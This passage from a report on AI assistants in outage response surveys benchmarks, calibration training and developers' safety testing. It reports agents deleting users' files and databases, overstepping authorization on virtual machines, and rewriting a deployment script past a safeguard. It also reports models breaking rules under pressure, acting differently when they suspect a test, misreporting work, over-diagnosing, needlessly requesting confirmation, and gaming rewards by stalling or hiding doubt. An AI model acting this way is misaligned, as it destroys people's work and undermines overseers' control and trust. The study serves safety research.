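The best score was 41.3, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, one fault with Kimi and two with Luna. Neither model is among the strongest available, as Tian and colleagues chose them for their price and kept each run below $8, so the results are a poor guide to what the best assistants could do.

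Runbook is a fixed table that matches each kind of alert to a rollback, a restart or extra copies of a service. It uses no AI, and it beat every agent except Keep-agent with Kimi. Keep-agent also uses fixed rules to group the alerts, then asks the model for a diagnosis and a repair. RAG gives the model the same request but has it group the alerts too. It scored 23.5 with Kimi, compared with 41.3 for Keep-agent, and 8.2 with Luna, compared with 31.3. At least with these models, simple written rules were useful for the routine part of the job.

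### Why so few repairs succeeded

Most of the methods that acted usually found the right service but applied a remedy that didn't work. With Kimi, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions were on services whose faults it never repaired. In one case, a faulty change configured Kubernetes to run a nonexistent version of a program. Claude Code identified the service, tried two configuration changes that didn't help, and then wrote a patch that the test's safety controls rejected. It rolled back at minute 52, two minutes before the fault was due to disappear and too late for the repair to take effect. When the same kind of fault occurred in another application, Keep-agent rolled back three minutes after it began. Claude Code would have done better to start with the rollback, a generic mitigation.

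The time limit is harsher than a real outage in one respect. The few successful repairs typically took between 7 and 13 minutes, about as long as the longest-lasting faults remained active. In shorter runs, with faults that stayed until the end, ReAct repaired 50% of them when there were five and 18% when there were ten. Those runs differed from the marathon in several ways, so Tian and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to the number of faults. But the repair rate near 2% doesn't mean that these agents could fix only 2% of outages.

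As faults accumulated, the agents wrote many more incident reports but still took few actions. ReAct with Kimi went from about 4 reports per session to 35, and ORBIT went from 13 to 152. An operator in such a session would have had to read all of these reports.

### Whether the agents made the outages worse

In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, customers had more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. The measurement is too rough for this count alone to be a strong argument against letting such agents act. ORBIT never changed anything, yet with Kimi the number of failed or slow requests was 93% of the number without intervention, so the figure can differ from 100% by at least 7 points for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. OpsMem, another of the methods, reached 124% with only five actions in three runs. The agents may therefore not have caused the small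 excesses. RAG's 150% is harder to dismiss, especially as 47% of its actions were on services with no active fault of their own.

RAG's risk was only 1.5%, because that measure accepts an action on any service that the fault might affect. An agent can act only on those services and still restart a healthy one. ReAct with Luna had the highest risk in the main results, 34.9%. With a different schedule of faults, ReAct with Kimi reached 59.3%, and its score for the same application fell from 20.1 to 7.3. Differences of a few points between methods therefore deserve little attention.

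### What the tests record about the three behaviors

None of these tests was designed to measure whether an assistant prefers reversible steps, flags its uncertainty or avoids bluffing, though some record something related.

| Test | What earns points | What it records about caution |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym | A correct diagnosis, and a healthy system at the end | Read-only commands before the first change, which earn nothing |
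| ITBench-AA | A complete list of causes | Innocent components on the list, which lower the score |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | The right cause, reached by the right steps | Whether the evidence supports the answer |
| SRE-Marathon | Grouping, locating and repairing faults | Actions outside the affected area, and forbidden operations, which halve the score |

SRE-Marathon comes closest to measuring the first behavior, because an action outside the affected area has too large a blast radius by definition. But neither live test records whether the agent could have undone its changes. An agent that deletes a service and rebuilds it correctly gets the same credit for the repair as one that rolls back a single setting. The difference doesn't matter in the demonstration shop, but at PocketOS, where the deleted volume also held the backups, choosing deletion could have ended the business.

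The scores don't measure confidence. An agent that is 95% sure of a wrong diagnosis gets the same score as one that calls it unlikely. Answering "I don't know" also scores the same as a wrong answer, so an agent scores best by always guessing. Training a model on these scores alone would reward bluffing. A damaging action lowers the score in SREGym only if it leaves the system unhealthy, and in SRE-Marathon only if it involves a forbidden operation. Tian and colleagues report risk and harm beside the score, and anyone choosing an agent should read those columns first.

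### Agents alone, and agents with an expert

SREGym, ITBench-AA and SRE-Marathon all test agents that work alone. When an assistant only advises, the operator can reject a bad repair, or may know that a low memory limit predates the outage by years. The assistant can also mislead the operator, and these benchmarks can't show which effect is larger.

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 750 multiple-choice questions about graphs from 63 real incidents at the monitoring company Datadog, such as when an anomaly began or which of two metrics changed first. GPT-5 answered 62.7% correctly, more than any other general-purpose model tested. Two Datadog experts averaged 72.7% on a quarter of the questions. Newer models may have closed the gap, since the comparison includes none released after early 2026.

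GPT-5 correctly answered the simplest question, whether a graph showed any anomaly, 82.0% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 84.7%. Engineers had posted these graphs while investigating incidents, so most showed an anomaly, and the test has few healthy graphs with which to measure false alarms.

The model and the experts tended to fail on different questions. GPT-5 got 58 questions wrong in the shared sample, and at least one expert got 46 of those right. Both experts got 23 wrong, and GPT-5 got 11 of those right. Xie and colleagues calculate that an expert and a model together could reach 87.2% if a perfect judge picked the correct answer whenever either had it.

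No operator can always tell whether the model is right. An expert who tossed a coin whenever the model disagreed would score about 68%, the average of the expert's and the model's own scores, and would do better to ignore the model. To benefit from the advice, the expert has to recognize when the model is more likely to be right. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people given just the model's usual explanations did this only slightly better than chance.

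## Training an assistant to check first and admit what it does not know

In the diagnosis tests above, an agent gains nothing by answering "I don't know". Most tests for comparing language models have the same flaw, so a model can learn to guess confidently long before anyone uses it on a network. Developers can counter this by changing how they score answers. They have also begun training coding agents not to destroy other people's work, with uneven results.

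### Why bluffing pays

A language model first learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern that would help it predict them. For example, it can't work out from the rest of a router's command language whether the number after `commit confirmed` is in minutes or seconds. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if one in five training examples concerns such a fact and the fact appears nowhere else in the training text, a well-calibrated model will give false answers at least roughly a fifth of the time. Details of obscure commands for less common equipment are probably facts of this kind.

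Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but the usual grading discourages it. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If an assistant is 70% sure of a restore command, it can expect 0.7 points for giving the command and none for admitting doubt. Even at 5% confidence, guessing has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software.

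Human preferences add to the problem. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward model learns the same preference. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated before this stage of training, and warn that calibration can get worse afterward.

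### Setting the penalty by what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold *t* and states it in the question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from giving it. That is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies the rule to the restore command that the assistant is 70% sure of.

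| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 |

The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

A model that answers readily does best when errors do little harm, while one that often declines to answer does best when they do serious harm. If the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every level by adjusting to it. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

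It is more practical for outages because the inequality for checking first already contains a threshold, 1 − *c*/*k*, where *c* is how long the check takes and *k* is the time a mistake wastes. Using this threshold as *t* makes the penalty *k*/*c* − 1. With a two-minute check, the model would lose 1.5 points for a wrong rollback that wastes 5 minutes and 64 points for a wrong reload that wastes 130 minutes. Training this way would encourage the model to guess about rollbacks but almost never about reloads.

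The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. An assistant that is 95% confident in commands that are right 70% of the time will still answer at a threshold of 90%, and lose an average of 2 points per answer. Repeated losses during training should make it more cautious, but the argument doesn't show how quickly or how widely. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

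### Teaching a model to state its doubts

Experiments suggest that assistants often have doubts they could state. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. An operator who asks how to restore a configuration without naming the router is asking a question with missing details. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where that training concentrates.

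These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The cause may persist, though. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and a model trained only on those never has to say that it cannot reach an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Teaching a model to report a doubt it already has should be easier than teaching it to recognize what it does not know.

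*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tries to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a numerical reward strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model gives an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward is highest, at 0.49, when it states 70% confidence. Overstating its confidence as 100% lowers the average to 0.40, and understating it as 10% lowers the average to 0.13.

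The model always gains by being right more often. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated but earns 0, while an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. In the experiments, this training improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary training that rewarded only right answers made calibration worse.

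The method would suit vendor-specific commands because an emulated router can grade thousands of them automatically. The developer would have to test what each command does, as well as whether the router accepts it. Otherwise the model would learn to be 99% confident that `affinity exclude red blue` is valid, which it is, but would not learn which links the command excludes.

Some commercial models have become more honest about failed checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a test that requires a broken search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit dishonesty, Sol misreported its work about four times as often. An operator needs the same honesty from an assistant when its request for router B's list of changes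 times out.

### Training agents to protect other people's work

OpenAI's system cards also give the most detailed public account of training against destructive commands. The company noticed that its Codex agents were more likely to attempt such commands when they found edits a user had made while the agents were working. An agent told to "clean the folder" could then delete someone's work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a simulated user that makes conflicting edits while the agent works. The agent earns a reward if it doesn't revert them. On a test of whether agents preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions, the new model scored 75%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 66% for GPT-5-Codex. The models differ in other ways too, so the simulated user may not account for the whole gain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*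 (2026) reports that OpenAI also instructed that later model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added a harder test in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's changes intact.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work in the long test | Undid exactly its own changes |
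|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex looked safe on the test that resembled its training, but it almost never undid its changes cleanly after a long session. OpenAI then trained its agents on that task too, and GPT-5.5 did much better, though it still failed about half the time. An assistant that has tried three repairs during an outage faces a similar problem, because it may have to undo its own changes without erasing a colleague's.

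Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also given its models extra cautious instructions. For GPT-5.6, it relied on training instead so that the model could work more independently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% for avoiding overwrites, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Both models finished the task without overwriting anything in only 44% of cases.

### The deletions of July 2026

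Soon after GPT-5.6 came out, developers reported that it had deleted their files. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists entire databases among the losses. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. In the most common case, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal files. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

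According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, the file deletions almost always happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox (a barrier that limits what the agent can touch) or automatic review of the agent's commands. A control outside the model would have prevented most of the damage.

The simulated user had taught earlier agents to leave other people's edits alone. In the home-folder cases, the agent was wrong about what its command would delete, just as GitLab's engineer was wrong about which server he was on. Printing `$HOME` first would have shown the mistake in under a second. Evidently, training a model to avoid one kind of destructive action doesn't guarantee that it will check its target before every deletion.

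OpenAI had seen a related failure inside the company. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. It couldn't find them under the names it had, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on them. It later acknowledged that somebody's unsaved work might be gone. If it had told the user that it couldn't find machines with those names, the user would have needed to write only a short reply.

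### Written rules and requests for approval

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to limit the side effects of their actions and to express uncertainty. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions and not to convey more confidence than it has. These are sensible rules for an outage, but the PocketOS agent broke an explicit rule against destructive commands, so a company still has to train the model to follow such rules.

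OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra work through a large and varied set of examples of the Model Spec's principles. It also trained the model to follow a confirmation policy, which lists when the model must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI then tested its models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task had a safe solution. The table lists some of the unwanted outcomes and how often the models caused them.

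| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, and Astra did well even without it. The policy didn't reduce service disruption, the outcome closest to an outage, for either model, though the increases are small enough to be chance. Still, a model may more easily recognize that it should ask before deleting something than before running a command that interrupts a service as a side effect, as Facebook's capacity check did.

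The evidence about Anthropic's models is less direct. *Claude Code*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic took transcripts that contained destructive actions, restarted each from an earlier point, and had a model judge what happened next. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, acted destructively 40% to 48% of the time. Mythos Preview did so much less often, though the notes give its rate as about 15% in one place and 18% to 25% in another. These rates come from situations in which an agent had previously acted destructively, and they are far higher than in ordinary use.

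An agent can also ask for confirmation too often. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a test environment around needless requests for confirmation, which it treats as a way of avoiding the task. During an outage, an assistant should ask before it reloads a router, but asking permission to read a log wastes the operator's time.

### Learning from emulated outages and expert records

None of this training involved a failing network or cloud service. Researchers could also train agents in the emulators they use for testing. For future work, Liu and colleagues propose using the successful runs from NetConfArena as demonstrations for a model to imitate, and the failed runs in preference pairs, which teach a model to favor the better of two attempts at a task.

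Training an assistant on every successful run would be a mistake. In SREGym, almost a third of STRATUS's successful repairs in a quiet system followed a wrong diagnosis. A model that imitated those runs might learn that the diagnosis doesn't matter. A developer could train it only on runs where the evidence supported the repair, or where the agent made a reversible change and described it as a trial.

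Google uses its own incidents instead. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a program that uses chat messages, incident notes and typed commands to reconstruct what the responders did and which explanations they considered. Google's agents learn from these timelines. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system also suggests what the mitigation was. The engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion, which produces reliable labels with little extra work.

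Google grades an agent's proposed mitigation strictly, giving no credit for "roll back" unless the agent names the right program and version. This discourages vague advice but can also penalize a good alternative. In the ticket shop, either moving the payments to router A or rolling back router B would have restored service. A record of the incident would include only the fix the operator chose, but an emulator can test both.

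Records of how experts work also include their shortcuts. Etsy's engineers twice released a change before the automatic tests had finished, which may have been reasonable for people who knew the code. An agent that copied this shortcut would take the same risk without knowing the code as well as they did.

### A reward function and three ways to exploit it

In an emulator, a developer can reward recovery and penalize damage automatically. One simple, invented reward for an hour-long practice outage would be

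reward = 10*V* − 5*G* − 3*U* − 4*W*.

*V* is 1 if service recovers within the hour and 0 otherwise. *G* is the number of regressions, meaning healthy functions the agent broke. *U* is the number of changes the agent made without first running a check to justify them, and *W* is the number of false statements it made without a warning. Each term encourages something an operator wants, but an agent could still score well by behaving badly.

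This scoring can encourage **stalling**, because an agent that does nothing scores 0. Suppose its best repair idea has a 30% chance of working and breaks one healthy function if it fails. Trying it scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 on average, so the agent scores higher by reading logs until the hour ends. Even an agent that knows the right repair has no reason to hurry, because recovery in minute 5 scores the same as recovery in minute 55.

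If the agent adds "this may be wrong" to every sentence, *W* is always 0. The agent incurs no penalty for these warnings, and the operator can no longer tell which one matters.

**Hiding doubt.** The agent can also keep *W* at 0 by leaving things out. It can recommend moving the payments to router A without mentioning that its request for A's load timed out. It has said nothing false, but the operator may overload A.

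A better version charges for time and asks for explicit confidence:

reward = 10*V* − 0.1*M* − 5*G* − 3*U* − 4*S*.

*M* is the number of minutes that customers go without the service. The agent may hand over to a simulated expert at any time, but the minutes still count until service returns. *S* is the average of (*q* − *y*)² over three questions that the agent must answer before every change: whether the suspected cause is right, whether the command will do what the operator wants on this device, and whether the operator can undo it.

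Leaving *S* aside, an hour of stalling now earns −6. If the expert needs 30 minutes, handing over at once earns 10 − 3 = 7. If the agent first spends 10 minutes on its own repair, which has a 30% chance of working, it earns 9 when the repair works and 1 when it fails and the expert takes over, for an average of 3.4. The agent should therefore hand over at once, and try its own repair first only when the chance of success is above 75%.

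Hedging every answer is no longer a good strategy either. An agent that answers "50%" to every question loses 4 × 0.25 = 1 point, while one that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time loses only 0.36 on average. The questions are fixed, so the agent can't avoid them by keeping quiet.

Another loophole is that an agent could silence the alerts, so the emulator has to measure *V* by sending requests as a customer would. An agent could also keep *U* at 0 by running an irrelevant check before each change. To prevent that, the developer would have to count only checks whose result could have given a reason not to make the change, which is hard to automate. The weights are also crude, because one regression is penalized as heavily as 50 minutes of downtime. That is too much for a slow web page and far too little for a deleted database with no backup.

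### Whether the training carries over to real outages

A model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. GPT-5.3-Codex's results fit this description. It scored 88% on a test of avoiding destructive actions but 8% on another test of preserving users' work.

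Anthropic also reports more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

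This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on drills alone. A model that has practiced a thousand times on emulated Cisco routers may learn to type `show` commands first without learning what they are for. Examples from many fields, with explanations of why a deletion needs more care than a reroute, might carry over better to unfamiliar devices. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test outage work, so this is a guess.

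OpenAI has some evidence that Astra's training carried over to new situations. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test with very hard hacking problems and a forbidden shortcut. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's training had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks but had not included such traps. In another test, written after the training, Sol looked for a way around barriers such as denied requests in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

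But Astra often suspects it is in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that it expressed this suspicion in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A model that is careful only when it thinks someone is grading it would also perform very well in an emulator.

The UK AI Security Institute found a different weakness in Astra during simulated hacking tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission before doing something questionable, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. An operator in the middle of an outage may not answer promptly either, so training an agent to ask is of little use unless it also learns to wait for the operator's answer.

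OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. A monitoring program flagged a serious violation, one that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in about one task in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. In one of Astra's violations, which was similar to outage work, a user had asked for emergency changes and wanted to deploy them from unreviewed code. When a safeguard blocked the deployment, Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception, which the user hadn't approved, and tried again.

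*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from measurements on everyday tasks. Operators need the narrower assurance that an assistant will check before it recommends a reload. The objection applies to that too, because ordinary coding tasks rarely involve situations where a hasty command could take down a whole network.

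Most of these methods have no test on outage work behind them.

| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Charging for wrong answers above a stated threshold | Theory |
| Rewarding calibrated confidence | Experiments on questions with known answers |
| Protecting a simulated user's edits | Coding tasks |
| Following a confirmation policy | Simulated workplace software |
| Learning from expert incident records | In use at Google on real incidents, with an unknown effect on caution |
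| Learning from runs on emulated networks | Proposal by Liu and colleagues |
| The reward function for practice outages | None; it is an illustration |

For agents that act on their own, controls such as sandboxes and approval gates should come first. They would have stopped most of the July deletions, and they work whatever the model has learned. They do much less when the assistant only advises, because the operator has permission to type anything. If the assistant confidently recommends the wrong restore command, no approval gate will stop the operator from running it on the router. A company with good controls therefore still needs a cautious model. Training matters most for assistants that only advise, and the developer can start with the easiest part, which is to stop rewarding guesses.

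## Building evaluations that simulate the pressure of an outage

An assistant that learned to check first in calm exercises may still give a risky command when an operator demands one and losses are growing. Most of the tests described so far would not reveal this, because they give an agent a broken system but no operator. To measure the effect of pressure, researchers have to vary the pressure while keeping the fault and the evidence the same.

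### How pressure reaches a language model

Stress makes engineers forget steps and take risks. A language model has no body to put under stress, so an outage can change its answers only through the text it receives, the evidence it can access and the limits on its work.

| Source of pressure | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|
| A running clock | Messages that give the time, or a cut-off that ends the work |
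| Mounting losses | Figures and warnings in the messages |
| An insistent or senior operator | Repeated demands, and the sender's name and rank |
| Missing or false information | Gaps and errors in the operator's report |
| Overlapping faults | More alerts to read and less time for each fault |
| A tempting shortcut | A command that promises to finish the job sooner |

The clock is the easiest of these to get wrong. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model is idle between messages and cannot directly sense how long the wait lasted. While writing, it could in theory estimate the time from the length of its output, but in practice models estimate badly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by four to seven times, and predicted minutes for work that took seconds. An assistant with this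 flaw might talk an operator out of a 15-second log search because it expects the search to take two minutes.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. With the time limit stated only at the start, copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. The rate rose to 32% when every message also gave the seconds remaining. Repeated reminders to act with urgency, without any numbers, worked even better. With a limit on turns instead of time, the same model almost always reached a deal.

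A line like "we have ten minutes" at the start of a test may therefore apply almost no time pressure, so every message needs to show the time remaining. The effect varied widely between models, though. Outages also differ from negotiations, because a negotiator running out of time should usually settle, while an operator who hurries may make things worse.

Overlapping faults, like those in SRE-Marathon, use up a fixed time allowance. A shortcut matters most when the safe route is slow or keeps failing. *InfraBench* (2026) reviewed action logs from 515 trials on infrastructure tasks and found three destructive file operations, including deleting a live database's copy of its data and wiping a machine so that it would rejoin its group after a network fault.

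### Healthy networks and unreliable reports

An operator often starts from somebody else's report of the problem, which may be vague or wrong. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, tested how agents handle such reports on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. Each of the 200 scenarios begins with a ticket, a written report from a user:

- In 80 scenarios, the ticket accurately describes a real fault.
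- In 72, the network is healthy and the ticket reports a fault that doesn't exist.
- In 24, there is a real fault, but the ticket blames a healthy device.
- In the other 24, the ticket gives the wrong cause for a real fault.

Of the three agents, Claude Code and SADE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ReAct ran on GPT-5. SADE also had playbooks for families of faults. All three had the same 22 tools and 20 turns, and attempted every scenario three times.

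The agents scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 when the ticket was accurate, 0.96 when it blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A real fault leaves evidence that contradicts a false ticket. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.82. The agents usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. Reporting a fault in a healthy system is called over-diagnosis. SADE did it most often because its playbooks gave it more kinds of fault to look for, although its reasoning was the best supported by evidence.

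Tseng and colleagues then rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways, leaving the networks unchanged. The table gives the share of answered runs in which each agent reported a fault, and the share of all runs that ended without an answer.

| How the ticket was written | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | No answer, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause (standard) | 24% | 11% | 16% | 5% |
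| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| The same, but unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% | 19% |
| Unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% | 22% |
| Non-technical, vague and apologetic | 32% | 20% | 39% | 11% |
| Vague but demanding | 27% | 19% | 37% | 13% |

When the researchers made the apologetic tickets demanding without changing the facts, over-diagnosis fell slightly, from 31% to 28% across the three agents. The agents did much worse on vague tickets, especially Claude Code. On tickets with no identifiers, it gave no answer in 49% of runs and reported a false fault in 74% of the rest, so it correctly found the network healthy in only about 13% of all runs on those tickets.

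Tseng and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from a lack of checkable detail, not from the reporter's confidence. Their figures only partly support this. Making the reporter unsure while keeping every address in the ticket lowered the average score by 0.18, and then removing the addresses lowered it by another 0.14. A confident reporter who blames a particular router gives the agent a definite claim to test, and the agent can stop once that claim proves false.

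The researchers wrote the tickets themselves, and the agents could not question the person reporting the problem. During an outage, a good assistant would answer "the internet is broken" with "Which site, and since when?", so a test needs an operator who can reply. It also needs healthy systems, so that "nothing is wrong with this router" is sometimes the right answer. Making the operator angry is a weak test on its own, and researchers should vary what the operator knows separately from how he says it.

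### Deadlines, threatened losses and insistence

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the experiments on pressure. It gave 12 models tasks that they could supposedly complete with either a safe tool or a forbidden one, but the safe tool always returned an error. The models then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, some about deadlines or financial losses, from senders ranging from automated systems to board members. Before any pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end, they had used it in 46.9%, with OpenAI's o3 lowest at 10.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 79.0%.

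Pressure may not explain the whole rise, because the models also had more chances to use the forbidden tool. A model with a 5% chance of using it at each of the 13 stages, however urgent the messages, would score 5% at the first stage and 49% by the last. A fair comparison would send some models 12 calm messages instead. The constant errors are also artificial, since a safe command usually works in a real outage but takes longer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks involved dangerous biology, chemistry, hacking and self-copying.

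When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, its use rose to 64.2%, although the instructions still warned of the consequences. A Prisma `diff` command wiped a live database, and network commands can have similarly misleading names.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026) made a better comparison in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. Eight models managed simulated investments for 30 rounds. The target return rose every ten rounds in one version and stayed the same in a matched control. No model broke the limit on risky holdings in the control. When the target exceeded what any permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate rose from zero to 87.5%.

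In separate one-off tests, all eight models refused when a user asked outright for a trade above the limit. When given only a target return, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time. An assistant that refuses to delete a database on request might likewise decide to delete it when an operator says only "get the site back". A test made up only of dangerous requests would miss this. However, the investment targets were impossible to meet within the rules, so the experiment is weaker evidence about outages in which a safe repair exists.

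*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes how an agent can justify breaking a rule. The agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying, and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It then wrote, "I must prioritize the user's arrival and book a flight as an exception." Across the paper's tests, GPT-4o's rate of following the rules fell from 71% to 55% under high pressure, while its task success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Asking the model to review its own plan first didn't help.

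Keeping urgent messages from the part of the agent that makes plans reduced the drop in rule-following from 22 percentage points to about 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang designed the high-pressure tasks so that the user's goal conflicted with a rule, which means the drops may partly reflect harder tasks. These models are also old now.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is relevant to testing how an assistant responds to an insistent operator. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes two outcomes of pushback: regressive sycophancy, in which the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one, and progressive sycophancy, in which it corrects an error. A test needs cases of both, because an insistent operator is sometimes right and the model should then change its answer.

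*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text. Pushback labeled "statement" distorted the models' reasoning most, and "conviction" distorted it least. Appeals to authority were stronger than social pressure in a single message but weaker when repeated. The order might differ for router commands, but the study is another reason not to rely on an emphatic tone. *SPINE* (2026) offers a pattern for a simulated operator. Its conversations last up to 25 turns, and each new challenge is based on what the model has just said, so the operator can react when the assistant asks for a check, which a fixed script couldn't do.

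### Drills and past outages as scenarios

Engineers already practice for outages. On a game day, a team deliberately breaks part of a system at an agreed time and rehearses the response. In Google's role-playing game "Wheel of Misfortune", one engineer plays the person on call. A colleague, usually working from a past outage, reads out the alert. The engineer says which graph they would open or command they would type, and the colleague describes what they would see.

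Researchers could use the format of an outage drill to test an assistant, with an emulator supplying the system output. Notes from past drills are useful because they record which mistakes competent people were tempted to make. But teams tend to choose instructive failures for drills, so a test built only from them would include too many surprising failures and too few routine ones, such as expired certificates.

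Past outages need editing before they can serve as tests. Ghosh and colleagues at Meta warn that postmortems mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, and that the original logs may have expired. The ticket shop's postmortem would probably name the faulty filter in its first paragraph, but at 14:08 nobody had looked at router B. The scenario's author has to work out what each check would have shown at each minute. A model may also have read a published postmortem during training, so the author should change other details as well as the company's name.

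### A proposed test

No one has run the following test, but most of its parts come from the experiments above. The test emulates routers from several makers and simulates customer traffic. A second language model plays the operator and names the router's maker but not its version.

1. The emulator starts the network, records which functions work and plants a fault.
2. The operator describes the problem and asks what to type.
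3. If the assistant asks for a read-only check or the version, the operator supplies the result.
4. If the assistant gives a command that changes something, the operator runs it exactly as written.
5. The run ends when service recovers or after 60 simulated minutes.

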